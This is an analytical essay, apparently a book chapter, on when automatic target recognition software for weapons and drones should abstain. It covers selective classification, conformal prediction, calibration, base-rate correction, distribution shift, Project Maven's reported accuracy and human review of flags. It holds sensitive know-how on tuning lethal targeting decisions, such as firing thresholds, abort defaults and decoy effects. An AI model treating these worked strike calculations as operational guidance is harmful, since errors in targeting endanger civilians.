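SelectiveNet has a shared body and three outputs, or "heads". The prediction head names the object. The selection head gives a number between 0 and 1, and the network answers only if this number is high enough. Training minimises the following quantity, where c is the coverage the user wants:

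selective risk + λ × (shortfall of coverage below c)²

Without the second term, the network could reduce its errors by answering almost nothing. Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ to 32, which heavily penalizes any shortfall in coverage. The third head is trained to label every training image, including the ones the network would decline. It is not used after training, but without it the body would learn poorly because it would learn from only some of the images.

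They tested the network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The table gives the error rate among answered images.

| Coverage | Cut-off on confidence | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 6.79 per cent | 6.79 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 4.55 per cent | 4.16 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 2.89 per cent | 2.43 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 1.05 per cent | 0.86 per cent |
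| 70 per cent | 0.42 per cent | 0.32 per cent |

Most of the gain came from the simple cut-off, which more than halved the error rate by declining a tenth of the images. The trained head removed about a sixth of the remaining errors. A third method, which runs each image through the network 100 times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary, did no better than the simple cut-off. The test was an easy one for abstention because the ten categories were equally common and the test images came from the same source as the training images.

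When the target coverage, or share of images answered, was 75 per cent, SelectiveNet answered 80 per cent of new images, and a classifier using a confidence cut-off chosen on the training images answered only 64 per cent. Designers can correct this by running a batch of new images through the network and moving the cut-off until the right share passes. In 95 per cent of cases, a batch of 5,000 images will bring coverage within about two percentage points of the target. This step needs no labels, so it does not measure how many of the answers are wrong.

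### Guarantees and what they assume

In an earlier paper (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to guarantee a limit on selective risk for an already trained network. The user sets a maximum error rate and an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. The procedure then tries a series of cut-offs on labelled images that the network has not seen. For each cut-off, it calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given the errors among the network's answers. It keeps a cut-off that lets the network answer as many images as possible while this upper limit stays below the user's maximum.

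The guarantee holds if the labelled images and the future ones are independent draws from the same population, which is hard to ensure in war. If a test produces no errors in n answers, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, so establishing a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 answers without an error. If an army wants that limit for "engage" answers alone, one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher, and the software engages 80 per cent of launchers, it would have to test about 3.75 million vehicles to collect 3,000 correct engagements.

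Adding launchers to the test would be much quicker, but it would raise the base rate and so violate the assumption. Testers would then have to correct for the real base rate, which they can usually only estimate.

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that produce a list of possible labels instead of a single one. The basic version works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on labelled images that it did not train on, and record how well the true label scored on each.
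2. Find the score that the true label reached on about 99 per cent of those images.
3. For a new object, list every label that scores at least that high.

A list that contains only "launcher" is an answer. A list with both "launcher" and "tanker" is an abstention on an ambiguous object, and an empty list suggests an unfamiliar one. The list will include the true label at least 99 per cent of the time even if the classifier is poor, though a poor classifier will give longer lists. This guarantee requires the calibration images and the new images to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. They are no longer exchangeable if the enemy starts hiding launchers under netting after calibration.

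The 99 per cent figure is also an average over all objects. Among 10,000 vehicles, 100 lists may leave out the true label, and those may include every list that contains only "launcher". A newer variant, conformal risk control, limits the average of some other loss the user chooses, such as the share of real targets missed. An army could choose a loss that counts wrongful engagements, but it would still need enough labelled examples of them.

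Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, examined when a stricter confidence cut-off improves the accuracy of the remaining answers. Raising the cut-off removes a band of cases. Accuracy on the rest rises if that band was less accurate than the cases above it, and falls if it was more accurate. Every increase in the cut-off will therefore maintain or improve accuracy only if no band of confidence is more accurate than all the cases above it combined.

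Doku tested this on film ratings, online shopping and hospital records. When the uncertainty came from a lack of data, as with a film that few people had rated, abstaining improved accuracy almost steadily. When it came from change over time, using the number of past ratings to decide when to abstain worked no better than abstaining at random. On the film data, accuracy fell at three steps where it should have risen. Using the disagreement between several models, or how recent the data were, reduced the number of such steps to one or two.

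The distinction also applies to target recognition, although these are not weapons data. A classifier may have trained on thousands of pictures of a launcher, all taken before the enemy repainted it. A confidence measure that counts similar training pictures would then be high, and moving the cut-off would not correct it. Doku advises checking on held-out data that accuracy rises with confidence before relying on any cut-off, and choosing a measure that suits the main source of uncertainty.

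### Non-declaration in target recognition

Researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school, have studied abstention in target recognition for two decades under the name "non-declaration". *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (Laine and Bauer, 2008) avoids explicit error costs because nobody can say exactly how much harm comes from confusing enemies with friends. Instead, commanders set limits on measures such as error rates and the share of non-declarations, and a computer searches for the combination of thresholds that performs best within those limits. The measure of performance includes time, so a system that needs many looks to find a target scores worse than one that finds it quickly.

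The system abstains when a score falls inside a window around the ordinary threshold. The search adjusts the centre and width of the window, so it can produce any pair of limits, including Chow's. *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option* (Laine, 2005) found that performance depended on the base rates, the number of looks, the permitted share of non-declarations and the acceptable error rates. Thresholds that suit one campaign may therefore be wrong for another.

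Albrecht (2005), in *Combat Identification with Sequential Observations, Rejection Option, and Out-of-Library Targets*, added vehicles that the classifier had never trained on and measured what share of the possible threshold settings satisfied all the commanders' limits. In some cases a quarter of the settings did so with one type of classifier, compared with 1 per cent for another type that matched images to stored templates. The first type would be easier to use in the field, because a small error in its thresholds is less likely to break a limit.

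*A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System* (Turnbaugh, 2009) uses a different rule for ambiguous objects. The system abstains if the gap between its two best scores is too small a fraction of the range from best to worst. Suppose the best label scores 0.48, the second 0.42 and the worst 0.01. The gap is 0.06 and the range is 0.47, so the gap is about 13 per cent of the range. The system gives the best label if the rule requires 10 per cent, but abstains if it requires 20 per cent.

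This rule does not catch unfamiliar vehicles, because a bus may resemble one of the known vehicles slightly and the others not at all. Turnbaugh therefore added a second detector. After the classifier chooses its best match, a small neural network checks the match and can overrule the label. The network is trained to tell that vehicle from the other known ones, and there is a separate network for each vehicle and each 15-degree range of viewing angles.

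Turnbaugh tested the system on radar data from 15 military vehicles, ten known and five unfamiliar. The table gives the results for one way of combining two radar channels. A critical error is confusing a hostile vehicle with a friendly or neutral one.

| Looks | Share of cases given a label | Critical errors | Unfamiliar vehicles recognised as unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 per cent | 7.5 per cent | 66 per cent |
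| 2 | 56 per cent | 5.2 per cent | 70 per cent |
| 5 | 59 per cent | 0.9 per cent | 86 per cent |
| 10 | 72 per cent | 0 | 95 per cent |

With one look, the system abstained on nearly half the cases and still made many critical errors. Taking more looks was far more effective, but they came from viewing angles one degree apart, and ten looks in good conditions would be hard to get from a drone under fire. When the radar looked down at a slightly steeper angle than in training, the share of unfamiliar vehicles recognised as unfamiliar after ten looks dropped from 95 to 88 per cent. The test included no buses or farm lorries.

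Abstention rates also varied between vehicles. In an earlier experiment with only the ten known vehicles, the system declined to classify 23 per cent of the images of one hostile vehicle and about two-thirds of those of another, compared with 42 per cent overall. An enemy who learned this would have good reason to use the second vehicle.

### Why a low selective risk can mean many wrongful strikes

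A system with a low selective risk can still be wrong about many of the vehicles it engages. Suppose it examines 10,000 vehicles, abstains on 1,000 and makes 10 errors on the other 9,000, for a selective risk of 0.11 per cent. If 8,980 of its answers were "not a target", all correct, and the other 20 were "engage", then all 10 errors are wrongful engagements, and half of the strikes hit the wrong vehicle.

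Selective risk would be the same if the system had answered "not a target" 9,000 times and missed 10 launchers, because it counts all errors equally. The thousands of easy cases also outweigh the few that matter. Weighting the errors by their costs distinguishes the two systems. With W at 99 and M at 1, the 10 wrongful strikes cost 990 in total and the 10 missed launchers cost 10.

A cap on selective risk has the same weakness. Franc and colleagues show that the error probability allowed for a single answer is never lower than the cap on the average, and can be much higher. Suppose the cap is 0.1 per cent and the system is certain to classify 9,000 obviously civilian vehicles correctly. It may then also answer 18 cases that are no better than coin tosses, because 9 expected errors in 9,018 answers is just under the cap. If those 18 answers are all "engage", the system can be expected to make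 nine wrongful strikes without exceeding the cap. Adding more empty roads to the search would leave room under the cap for more wrongful strikes.

The remedy is to measure risk separately for each answer. For "engage", the risk is the share of engagements that are wrong, or one minus the precision. For "not a target", it is the share of dismissed vehicles that were targets. In the first example these risks are 50 per cent and zero. A commander can cap each risk with its own threshold. Turnbaugh credits Fumera and colleagues with showing that separate thresholds for each class can do better than Chow's single threshold when the probabilities are only estimates, as they always are in practice.

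Measuring results separately for each answer may still not be enough, because errors can concentrate in one kind of place or one group of people. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Jones and colleagues that abstention can improve overall accuracy while harming some demographic groups. In an invented example, a system labels 1,000 vehicles on main roads and 100 on farms, and its designers then let it abstain when its confidence is low.

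| | Errors if it must answer | Errors if it may abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Main roads | 100 of 1,000 (10 per cent) | 8 of 800 (1 per cent) |
| Farms | 20 of 100 (20 per cent) | 14 of 50 (28 per cent) |
| Total | 120 of 1,100 (11 per cent) | 22 of 850 (2.6 per cent) |

On main roads, the system would have mislabelled 92 of the 200 cases it declined to label, so abstaining helped. On farms, it often labelled combine harvesters as military vehicles with high confidence, so it would have been more accurate on the cases it dropped than on those it kept. Abstaining still reduced the number of mislabelled farm vehicles from 20 to 14, but more than a quarter of the remaining farm labels were wrong, so the overall error rate of 2.6 per cent is not a reason to trust them.

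Lenders and colleagues propose a classifier that abstains on predictions that look unfair as well as on uncertain ones. It checks whether a person belongs to a group that the classifier tends to treat badly, then compares the prediction with the outcomes of similar people from other groups. If the prediction looks unfair but the classifier is confident, it abstains and gives a human reviewer the reason. The method reduced the differences in error rates between groups.

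A similar method could flag a weapon's labels in districts where the weapon has made many mistakes. But it should not reverse predictions that look both unfair and uncertain, as the original classifier does. In a weapon, a reversal could turn a doubtful "not a target" into "engage", when the sensible response to doubt is to hold fire.

### Abstaining after launch

A classifier on a weapon in flight can abstain only for a limited time, whereas one that sorts photographs can leave a photograph unlabelled indefinitely. While time remains, the weapon can circle or take another look, but then it must strike or abort. A loitering munition, a small drone that carries a warhead and circles while it searches, may have half an hour. A missile that flies at 250 metres a second and first detects the target from 5 kilometres away has 20 seconds.

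Looking again is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. Suppose a drone's software gives a vehicle a 50 per cent chance of being a launcher, and the cost ratio is 99. If the software flagged the vehicle on another pass, the probability would rise to 97.9 per cent, still below the 99 per cent needed to fire. A drone with fuel for only one more pass would therefore gain nothing by making it. If the drone could make two passes and their errors were independent, a second flag would raise the probability to 99.96 per cent and the drone would fire. The option of two passes lowers the expected cost from 0.5 to about 0.07, a benefit that a designer who considered only the next pass would miss.

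The standard statistical procedure for this is the sequential probability ratio test, which multiplies together the likelihood ratios of successive looks and stops when the product passes an upper limit or falls below a lower one. Koch, Haschke and Malone (2004), in the Sandia National Laboratories report *Markov Sequential Pattern Recognition*, note that it minimises the expected number of observations before a decision. The standard version assumes that the looks are independent and that the object belongs to one of the known classes, and their report deals with cases where these assumptions fail. The test has no time limit, so a weapon also needs a deadline.

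The deadline can change the decision without any new evidence. In the depot, two flags gave a 99.2 per cent chance of a launcher, and the drone looked again because the threshold for firing was 99.9 per cent. If its fuel runs out a minute later, before the third look, the drone can no longer abstain. The threshold then returns to 99 per cent, and the cost calculation favours firing at the same vehicle.

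This is consistent, because waiting had a low expected cost before and is now impossible, but a commander may reasonably reject it. Keeping the stricter threshold to the end raises the expected cost only a little in this case, from 0.83 for firing to 0.99 for holding fire.

An abort has its own cost too. Some drones can fly home and land, but a missile has to come down somewhere. Let D be the expected harm from the abort itself. Firing is then the cheaper choice when (1 − p)W is less than pM + D, which rearranges to:

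p > (W − D)/(W + M)

If the harm from striking the wrong object (W) is 99, the harm from missing a real target (M) is 1, and aborting does no harm (D is 0), the weapon should strike only when the probability that the object is a target is above 99 per cent. If the only place to crash after aborting is a crowded town and D is 9, that threshold falls to 90 per cent. Planners can avoid lowering the threshold by choosing an empty crash area within reach before the launch, or by not launching if there isn't one.

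The designers also have to decide what the weapon does if time runs out before it has classified the object. If it strikes its last aim point by default, every unresolved case becomes an attack. If it aborts by default, it will miss some real targets, and an enemy can exploit that by creating doubt with smoke or decoys. With W at 99 and M at 1, aborting is the better default unless the estimated probability that the object is a valid target is at least 99 per cent or aborting is dangerous.

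A weapon that defers to a human operator also needs a default for when the operator can't be reached. If jamming cuts the link, the weapon can either abort or act on its own classification. If it is designed to do the latter, it is an autonomous weapon whenever the enemy jams it, even if an operator approves every strike in peacetime trials.

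## Calibration: when a stated confidence can be believed

The rules for firing and for abstaining both use p, the probability that an object is a target. In practice p is a score from the software, and the rules fail if that score is not an accurate probability. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of all the vehicles to which it gives a 90 per cent chance of being a launcher, 90 per cent should be launchers.

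Calibration differs from both accuracy and the ability to rank likely targets above unlikely ones. Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher. Software that gives every vehicle a 0.1 per cent chance of being a launcher is perfectly calibrated. If it dismisses them all, it is also 99.9 per cent accurate, but it doesn't help find launchers. Other software might give every launcher 60 per cent and everything else 55 per cent. It ranks the vehicles perfectly, but neither number is a usable probability. Engineers could repair these scores by replacing 60 with 100 and 55 with 0, but no such replacement would help the first software, because it gives every vehicle the same score. A ROC curve shows only the ranking, so a system with an excellent curve may still be badly calibrated.

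### A reliability table

To check calibration, testers sort cases into bands by stated confidence, then compare each band's average stated confidence with the share of its cases that are real targets. They can present the results as a reliability table or plot them as a reliability diagram. The example table uses invented numbers for 1,000 vehicles.

| Stated chance of a launcher | Vehicles | Average stated chance | Launchers | Actual share | Gap in percentage points |
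|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 per cent | 900 | 2 per cent | 18 | 2 per cent | 0 |
| 10 to 50 per cent | 50 | 30 per cent | 14 | 28 per cent | 2 |
| 50 to 90 per cent | 30 | 70 per cent | 18 | 60 per cent | 10 |
| 90 to 100 per cent | 20 | 98 per cent | 14 | 70 per cent | 28 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the share of vehicles in each band:

0.90 × 0 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.03 × 10 + 0.02 × 28 = 0.96 percentage points

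The average error is less than one point, but a force with a firing threshold of 90 per cent strikes only the 20 vehicles in the top band, where it would expect 0.4 mistakes and make six. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any band, is 28 points here and is a much better warning of these mistakes. Adding another 9,000 family cars to the test, all with correct low scores, would reduce the expected calibration error to about 0.1 points, but the same six strikes would still be wrong.

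The top band is also the hardest to measure, because it holds few cases. With 14 launchers among 20 vehicles, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 46 to 88 per cent. This interval excludes the stated 98 per cent, but confirming a figure that high would take a far larger test.

A confidence band can look well calibrated because two errors cancel. Suppose the software labels 100 vehicles as launchers, each with 90 per cent confidence. Half are on main roads, where all are launchers, and half are on farms, where only 80 per cent are. Overall, 90 per cent are launchers, which matches the stated confidence, but on farms the software is wrong twice as often as that confidence implies.

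### Correcting a score for rarity

Scores depend on how common targets were in the training data. Engineers often train on equal numbers of targets and non-targets, because a network that saw one launcher in every thousand images would learn little about launchers. The scores then suit a world in which half of all vehicles are launchers. Bayes' rule supplies the correction:

corrected odds = stated odds × (odds of a target in the field ÷ odds of a target in training)

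A score of 99 per cent means odds of 99 to 1 that an object is a target. The training data had equal numbers of targets and non-targets, or prior odds of 1 to 1. If one object in 1,000 in the field is a target, the prior odds there are 1 to 999. The corrected odds are then 99 to 999, a probability of 9 per cent, so about ten in eleven objects with that score would not be targets.

| Score after half-and-half training | 1 target in 10 objects | 1 target in 100 | 1 target in 1,000 |
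|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 50 per cent | 8 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 92 per cent | 50 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 99.1 per cent | 91 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 99.99 per cent | 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent | 91 per cent |

The correction works because the stated odds are the likelihood ratio multiplied by the training odds. Dividing by the training odds leaves the likelihood ratio, which is the evidence from the picture alone, and multiplying that by the field odds gives the corrected odds. For the corrected confidence to reach 99 per cent at one target in 1,000, the original score would have to be about 99.999 per cent.

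The correction assumes that the scores were accurate for the training mix. If the network is overconfident, and is right only 95 per cent of the time when it reports 99, the corrected figure falls from 9 per cent to about 2. The correction also assumes that the base rate in the field is known. If one vehicle in 200 is a launcher, a score of 99 per cent becomes 33 per cent instead of 9.

A stronger assumption is that only the proportions have changed. Launchers must look as they did in training, and the non-targets must be the same mix of objects. If the training set contrasted launchers with family cars and the drone is now over a depot full of fuel tankers, the likelihood ratio is wrong. The formula can't be used for a network trained only on MSTAR's ten vehicles, because that network has no non-target class whose frequency could be adjusted.

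If engineers have already calibrated the scores on a representative sample from the field, the scores include the base rate and should not be corrected for it again.

### When targets and scenes change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it processes in use. A change in the base rate is easy to correct for, but changes in appearance are harder because they alter the evidence the score provides about each vehicle, and no simple formula undoes them.

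Viewing angle is the best-measured example. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect radar most strongly. Shaya measured the effect by training networks on 230 images of each of 40 civilian vehicle types and testing them at steeper or shallower angles.

| Gap to the nearest training angle | Average share of vehicles named correctly |
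|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 57 per cent |
| 30 degrees | 39 per cent |
| 45 degrees | 26 per cent |

Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent on new images from that angle. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. Results also varied widely around the averages. A network trained at 45 degrees, for example, scored 72 per cent at 30 degrees but only 42 per cent at 60. The standard MSTAR test changes the radar angle by only two degrees, from 17 to 15, so a high score on it is weak evidence of how well a network would perform when a drone approaches from a different height.

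Changing the sensor can cause a similar problem. Dougherty describes a programme that updated its sensor between development and production, then found that its expensive library of target signatures worked less well with the new sensor.

Weather also affects how well recognition software works. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of Project Maven, says in a Carnegie Endowment podcast that the project's software was not adapted to snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 (Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*).

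Camouflage is a distribution shift that the enemy creates on purpose. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, says automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He recommends the technology for large offensives against targets in the open (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*).

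Decoys do the opposite by making non-targets look like targets. In the search of 10,000 vehicles for ten launchers, a false-positive rate of 1 in 20,000 gave 95 per cent precision. If the enemy then sets out 50 decoys that the software flags as readily as real launchers, it will flag on average 9.5 launchers, 47.5 decoys and 0.5 other vehicles, and precision will drop to 17 per cent. The confidence scores will stay just as high, because the decoys match what the software learned to recognise as a launcher.

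### The Air Force test disclosed in 2021

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by Defense One, reports a well-known case of misplaced confidence in target recognition, described by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. An experimental program was trained on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from a slanting angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its stated confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

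A commander who considers a wrongful strike nine times as bad as a miss has a firing threshold of 90 per cent. If the true probability that the target is genuine is 25 per cent, firing makes sense only when a wrongful strike is less than a third as bad as a miss.

The case is good evidence that a large gap can occur, but poor evidence of how large it usually is. Defense One's report doesn't give the number of images, define accuracy or break down the results by confidence band. The test also changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so it can't show which change caused the poor result. Livingstone later wrote that the program had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but the original report describes a test of an experimental program, not its use in the field.

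### What is known about Maven's accuracy

The same 2026 report in Air Force Times repeats the most widely quoted figures for Maven. The software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, in Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*. The Pentagon has since had years to retrain the software, so the figures do not measure the accuracy of the system used against Iran in 2026.

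A single accuracy figure doesn't measure calibration. Software that is right 60 per cent of the time can still be useful if it gives low confidence to the cases it gets wrong, because an analyst then knows which ones to check. The accuracy figure also doesn't give the false-positive rate, which largely determines precision when targets are rare.

More than half of the detections by Maven's algorithms were wrong in Somalia, where they were first used, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. Yet during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Manson explains in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), that the early software analyzed each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off and distracted the operators.

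After the poor start in Ukraine, American teams collected new satellite pictures, had the algorithms retrained overnight and began finding the Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. By Kraus's account, one American corps used Maven to pass on as many as 267 possible targets in a day. That figure does not show how many were correct. Manson told Bateman that target recognition on board drones had not been successful, though the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer.

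Official statements since then are more favourable but contain almost no numbers. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's image analysis in 2023. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving Maven's models "to meet or exceed" human performance among the programme's achievements, but gives no test results. NGA has also begun accrediting image-recognition models for accuracy and reliability. One of the first two to pass belongs to Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI Whitworth Says*, which gives no scores. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, the only improvement NGA's director quantified was an 80 per cent cut in delay over a year.

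Maven has very probably improved since 2024, but no published figure shows by how much, and no version has a public reliability table. Shelby Pierson, a former NGA director for analysis, considers the technology mature and blames institutions for its slow adoption. Even so, Pierson's *Sensing the Threat* (2026) finds "limited doctrine for handling confidence scores". An analyst may therefore see a well-calibrated confidence score of 70 per cent and have no agreed rule for using it.

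### Calibration studies on radar and infrared images

Published research gives more numbers, but for much smaller systems. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, compared ways of correcting a network's confidence on MSTAR. They trained on images from one viewing angle, tested on images from others, and repeated the comparison with as little as a tenth of the training data.

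Isotonic regression corrects confidences by fitting a rising curve that converts each stated confidence into the share of correct answers observed at that level. Bayesian binning makes a similar conversion using bands of confidence, averaging over many ways of drawing the bands. Both methods improved calibration little and sometimes made it worse. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all scores with a single constant, did best throughout.

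With a tenth of the data, the results of Bayesian binning depended heavily on one setting that engineers have to choose. The expected calibration error was 30 percentage points with one value and 6 with another. Even with the better value, the worst band was off by 18 points, and strikes could come from that band.

Because MSTAR has no civilian look-alikes, good calibration there does not establish how often a confident "tank" is really a tractor.

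*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) studied software that finds people in infrared images taken from drones. The software draws a box around each person, and testers usually count the box as correct if it overlaps the true one by enough. When a person is only a few pixels tall, a box that is visibly on the person can fail this test, so the definition of "correct" distorts the measured calibration. Training the software with a more gradual measure of how close the two boxes are reduced the error.

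The calibration error was highest where people stood out least from the background, and the new measure helped most there. Keeping the original pairings of people and backgrounds in the training images raised the calibration error in these low-contrast scenes by 2.3 points without reducing detection accuracy, so a team that tracked only accuracy would have missed the increase. Isotonic regression did poorly on MSTAR but reduced the error further here, so a recalibration method that works on one sensor can't be assumed to work on another.

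*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) describes software that detects drones and estimates how uncertain it is about each drone's position. In colour video, this uncertainty was higher when the software placed the drone badly. In infrared, it was about the same whether the software succeeded or failed, for drones of every apparent size, and the cause is unknown. Recalibration cannot fix this failure of ranking, because good and bad detections that have the same score would still have the same score afterwards.

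### Repairs, and what shift does to them

Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a constant, T, before turning them into confidences. With two possible labels, a T of 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so a confidence of 99 per cent (odds of 99 to 1) becomes 91 per cent (about 10 to 1). Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled images, which takes little data because T is the only number to estimate.

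The weakness of this method is that T is chosen to suit one set of images and may not suit others. Shaya's networks correctly named 96.8 per cent of vehicles in held-out images from the scenes they had trained on, but only 22.8 per cent in new scenes. Shaya did not measure confidence, but calibration on the familiar scenes would have aimed for an average confidence of about 97 per cent, and the method would not have lowered that figure for new scenes.

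Temperature scaling also never changes which label scores highest, so with two labels, confidence in the chosen label can't fall below 50 per cent. If the Air Force program was choosing between two labels, no temperature could have lowered its confidence from 90 per cent to 25. For the same reason, temperature scaling can't replace the base-rate correction, which must lower 99 per cent to 9.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately, usually from different random starting points, whose scores the system averages. If five networks give a vehicle scores of 98, 97, 95, 60 and 20 per cent, the average is 74, and the disagreement is a warning. An ensemble can help under shift, as it did with Doku's film ratings, because networks that agree on familiar cases may score unfamiliar ones differently.

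But networks trained on the same images can learn the same misleading association. If all five have learned to associate tanks with grass, all five may be 98 per cent confident that a tractor in a meadow is a tank. Shaya trained three copies of each network. In new scenes accuracy fell by 74 percentage points, and the copies differed by only about one point. The copies may still have erred on different images, in which case averaging would have lowered their confidence. But retraining on the same data did not prevent the fall in accuracy.

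Detectors of unfamiliar inputs label an image "unknown" when its strangeness score is above a threshold, as *Open Horizons* (2025) explains. *TriScore* (2026) compares many such detectors on everyday photographs and handwritten digits, with some categories left out of training. At the usual setting, which accepts 95 per cent of familiar objects, the paper's new method also accepted 50 per cent of unknown ones on average. Two rival detectors accepted 48 and 49 per cent, and a simple cut-off on the network's confidence accepted 51 per cent, so the specialised detectors improved on the simple cut-off very little in these tests.

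The results vary widely around the averages. The plain cut-off let through 12 per cent of unknown digits but 70 per cent of the unknown objects in one set of photographs. The resemblance between unknown and known objects probably explains part of this difference. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) reports that its uncertainty measure, which is based on how much the answer changes when the network is slightly altered, can fail when the two closely resemble each other. For a weapon, those unknown objects are the fuel tankers and farm lorries that it most needs to reject.

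Shift also makes it harder for these detectors to separate listed vehicles from unlisted ones. A listed launcher in snow looks unfamiliar, as does an unlisted bus, so a detector accepts both or rejects both, depending on how strict it is. Turnbaugh's detector, for example, flagged fewer unlisted vehicles when the radar looked down more steeply than in training.

Some newer methods update the network during use to adapt it to new conditions. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li, 2026) tested four of them on photographs corrupted by noise, blur and other effects, mixed with objects from unknown categories. The methods struggled to name familiar objects correctly and reject unknown ones at the same time. They also failed to keep all the unknown objects out of their updates. If buses were an unknown category, a weapon with this fault could gradually update its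 network as if they were launchers.

The most reliable fix is to collect labelled images in the new conditions, then retrain and recalibrate the model, as the Maven teams did in Ukraine. Simulated images are a partial substitute. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) notes that the makers of one well-known set matched their simulations to real measurements using detailed knowledge of each vehicle, which an army would rarely have about enemy vehicles. Pierson adds that, inside the Pentagon, secrecy rules often keep developers from getting the images they need, and approval procedures prevent changes to a model while the enemy keeps changing its camouflage.

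### A correct match to an outdated label

Even a perfectly calibrated match can mislead if the database entry is out of date. Suppose a database lists a building as a military headquarters, and software matches a new satellite picture to that entry with 99.9 per cent confidence. The match is correct, but the headquarters moved out years ago and the building is now a school. The confidence measures only whether the picture shows the listed building, not whether the listing is still true. Preliminary findings on the American strike at Minab in Iran point to outdated intelligence of this sort, according to Air Force Times.

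The probability that the building is a lawful target is at most the probability of a correct match times the probability that the label is still correct. If one entry in 20 is out of date, a 99.9 per cent match gives at most 94.9 per cent, and a perfect match would give at most 95 per cent. A commander who needs 99 per cent could not reach that by improving the software.

The age of a label gives a rough idea of the risk that it is wrong. If 2 per cent of listed buildings change their use each year, a label checked five years ago has a 90 per cent chance of still being right, and one checked ten years ago has an 82 per cent chance. A system could show the date of the last check beside the match score, or not propose targets whose labels are too old. Only new evidence about who uses the building now can raise the probability again.

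## What people do with rare alarms and with cases passed to them

Deferral gives a person the cases that the software handles worst. It helps only if that person judges those cases better than the software would have, and by enough to justify the review time.

Suppose software examines 1,000 vehicles and passes the 100 with the least certain scores to an analyst. If it had to label those 100 itself, it would get 30 wrong. An analyst who gets 20 wrong removes 10 errors. An analyst who gets 35 wrong adds five, even if the same analyst would easily beat the software on the other 900. When a wrongful engagement and a missed target have different costs, the comparison has to use costs instead of counts:

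analyst's expected cost + cost of the review < software's expected cost

All three terms refer only to the cases passed to a person, but published comparisons are rarely limited to those cases. The Pentagon's figures for Maven, 84 per cent correct for analysts and 60 per cent for the software, don't show which does better on a vehicle half hidden by dust, where the analyst may be guessing too.

Researchers have been slow to make even simple comparisons between people and software on the same pictures. In 1993 the US Air Force tried out a target recogniser in the targeting pod of an F-16 fighter, then tested several other recognisers in the laboratory without planning to compare them with people. *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task* (Turner, 1995) developed a measure that would work for both and tested 12 people on infrared video from the flights. The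 participants found fewer targets at longer range, and the decline was steeper in humid air. Distance and haze also degrade the picture for software, so a case that the software passes to a person may be hard for that person too if they have only the same picture.

### A second check that tends to agree

Reviewers may also approve the software's flags without really judging them. In the road search, with 10 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, the software flags on average 9.5 launchers and about 200 other vehicles. Suppose an analyst reviews every flag and, when judging carefully, approves 90 per cent of the launchers and 5 per cent of the others. On some flags, though, the analyst is tired, hurried or trusting, and approves without judging.

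| Share of flags approved without judging | Launchers approved | Other vehicles approved | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 10 | 46 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 8.6 | 29 | 23 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 8.8 | 57 | 13 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 9.0 | 105 | 8 per cent |
| All | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5 per cent |

Waving through one flag in ten nearly triples the number of wrongly approved vehicles, because most of the flags are false. If a is the share approved without judging, and h and f are the shares of real targets and non-targets that the analyst approves when judging, the likelihood ratio of an approval is:

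(a + (1 − a)h) / (a + (1 − a)f)

The numerator of this fraction is at most 1 and the denominator is at least a, so the ratio can't exceed 1/a however skilled the analyst is. Raising this list to 95 per cent precision takes a likelihood ratio of about 400, so even an analyst who never erred when judging could approve at most about one flag in 400 without judging it.

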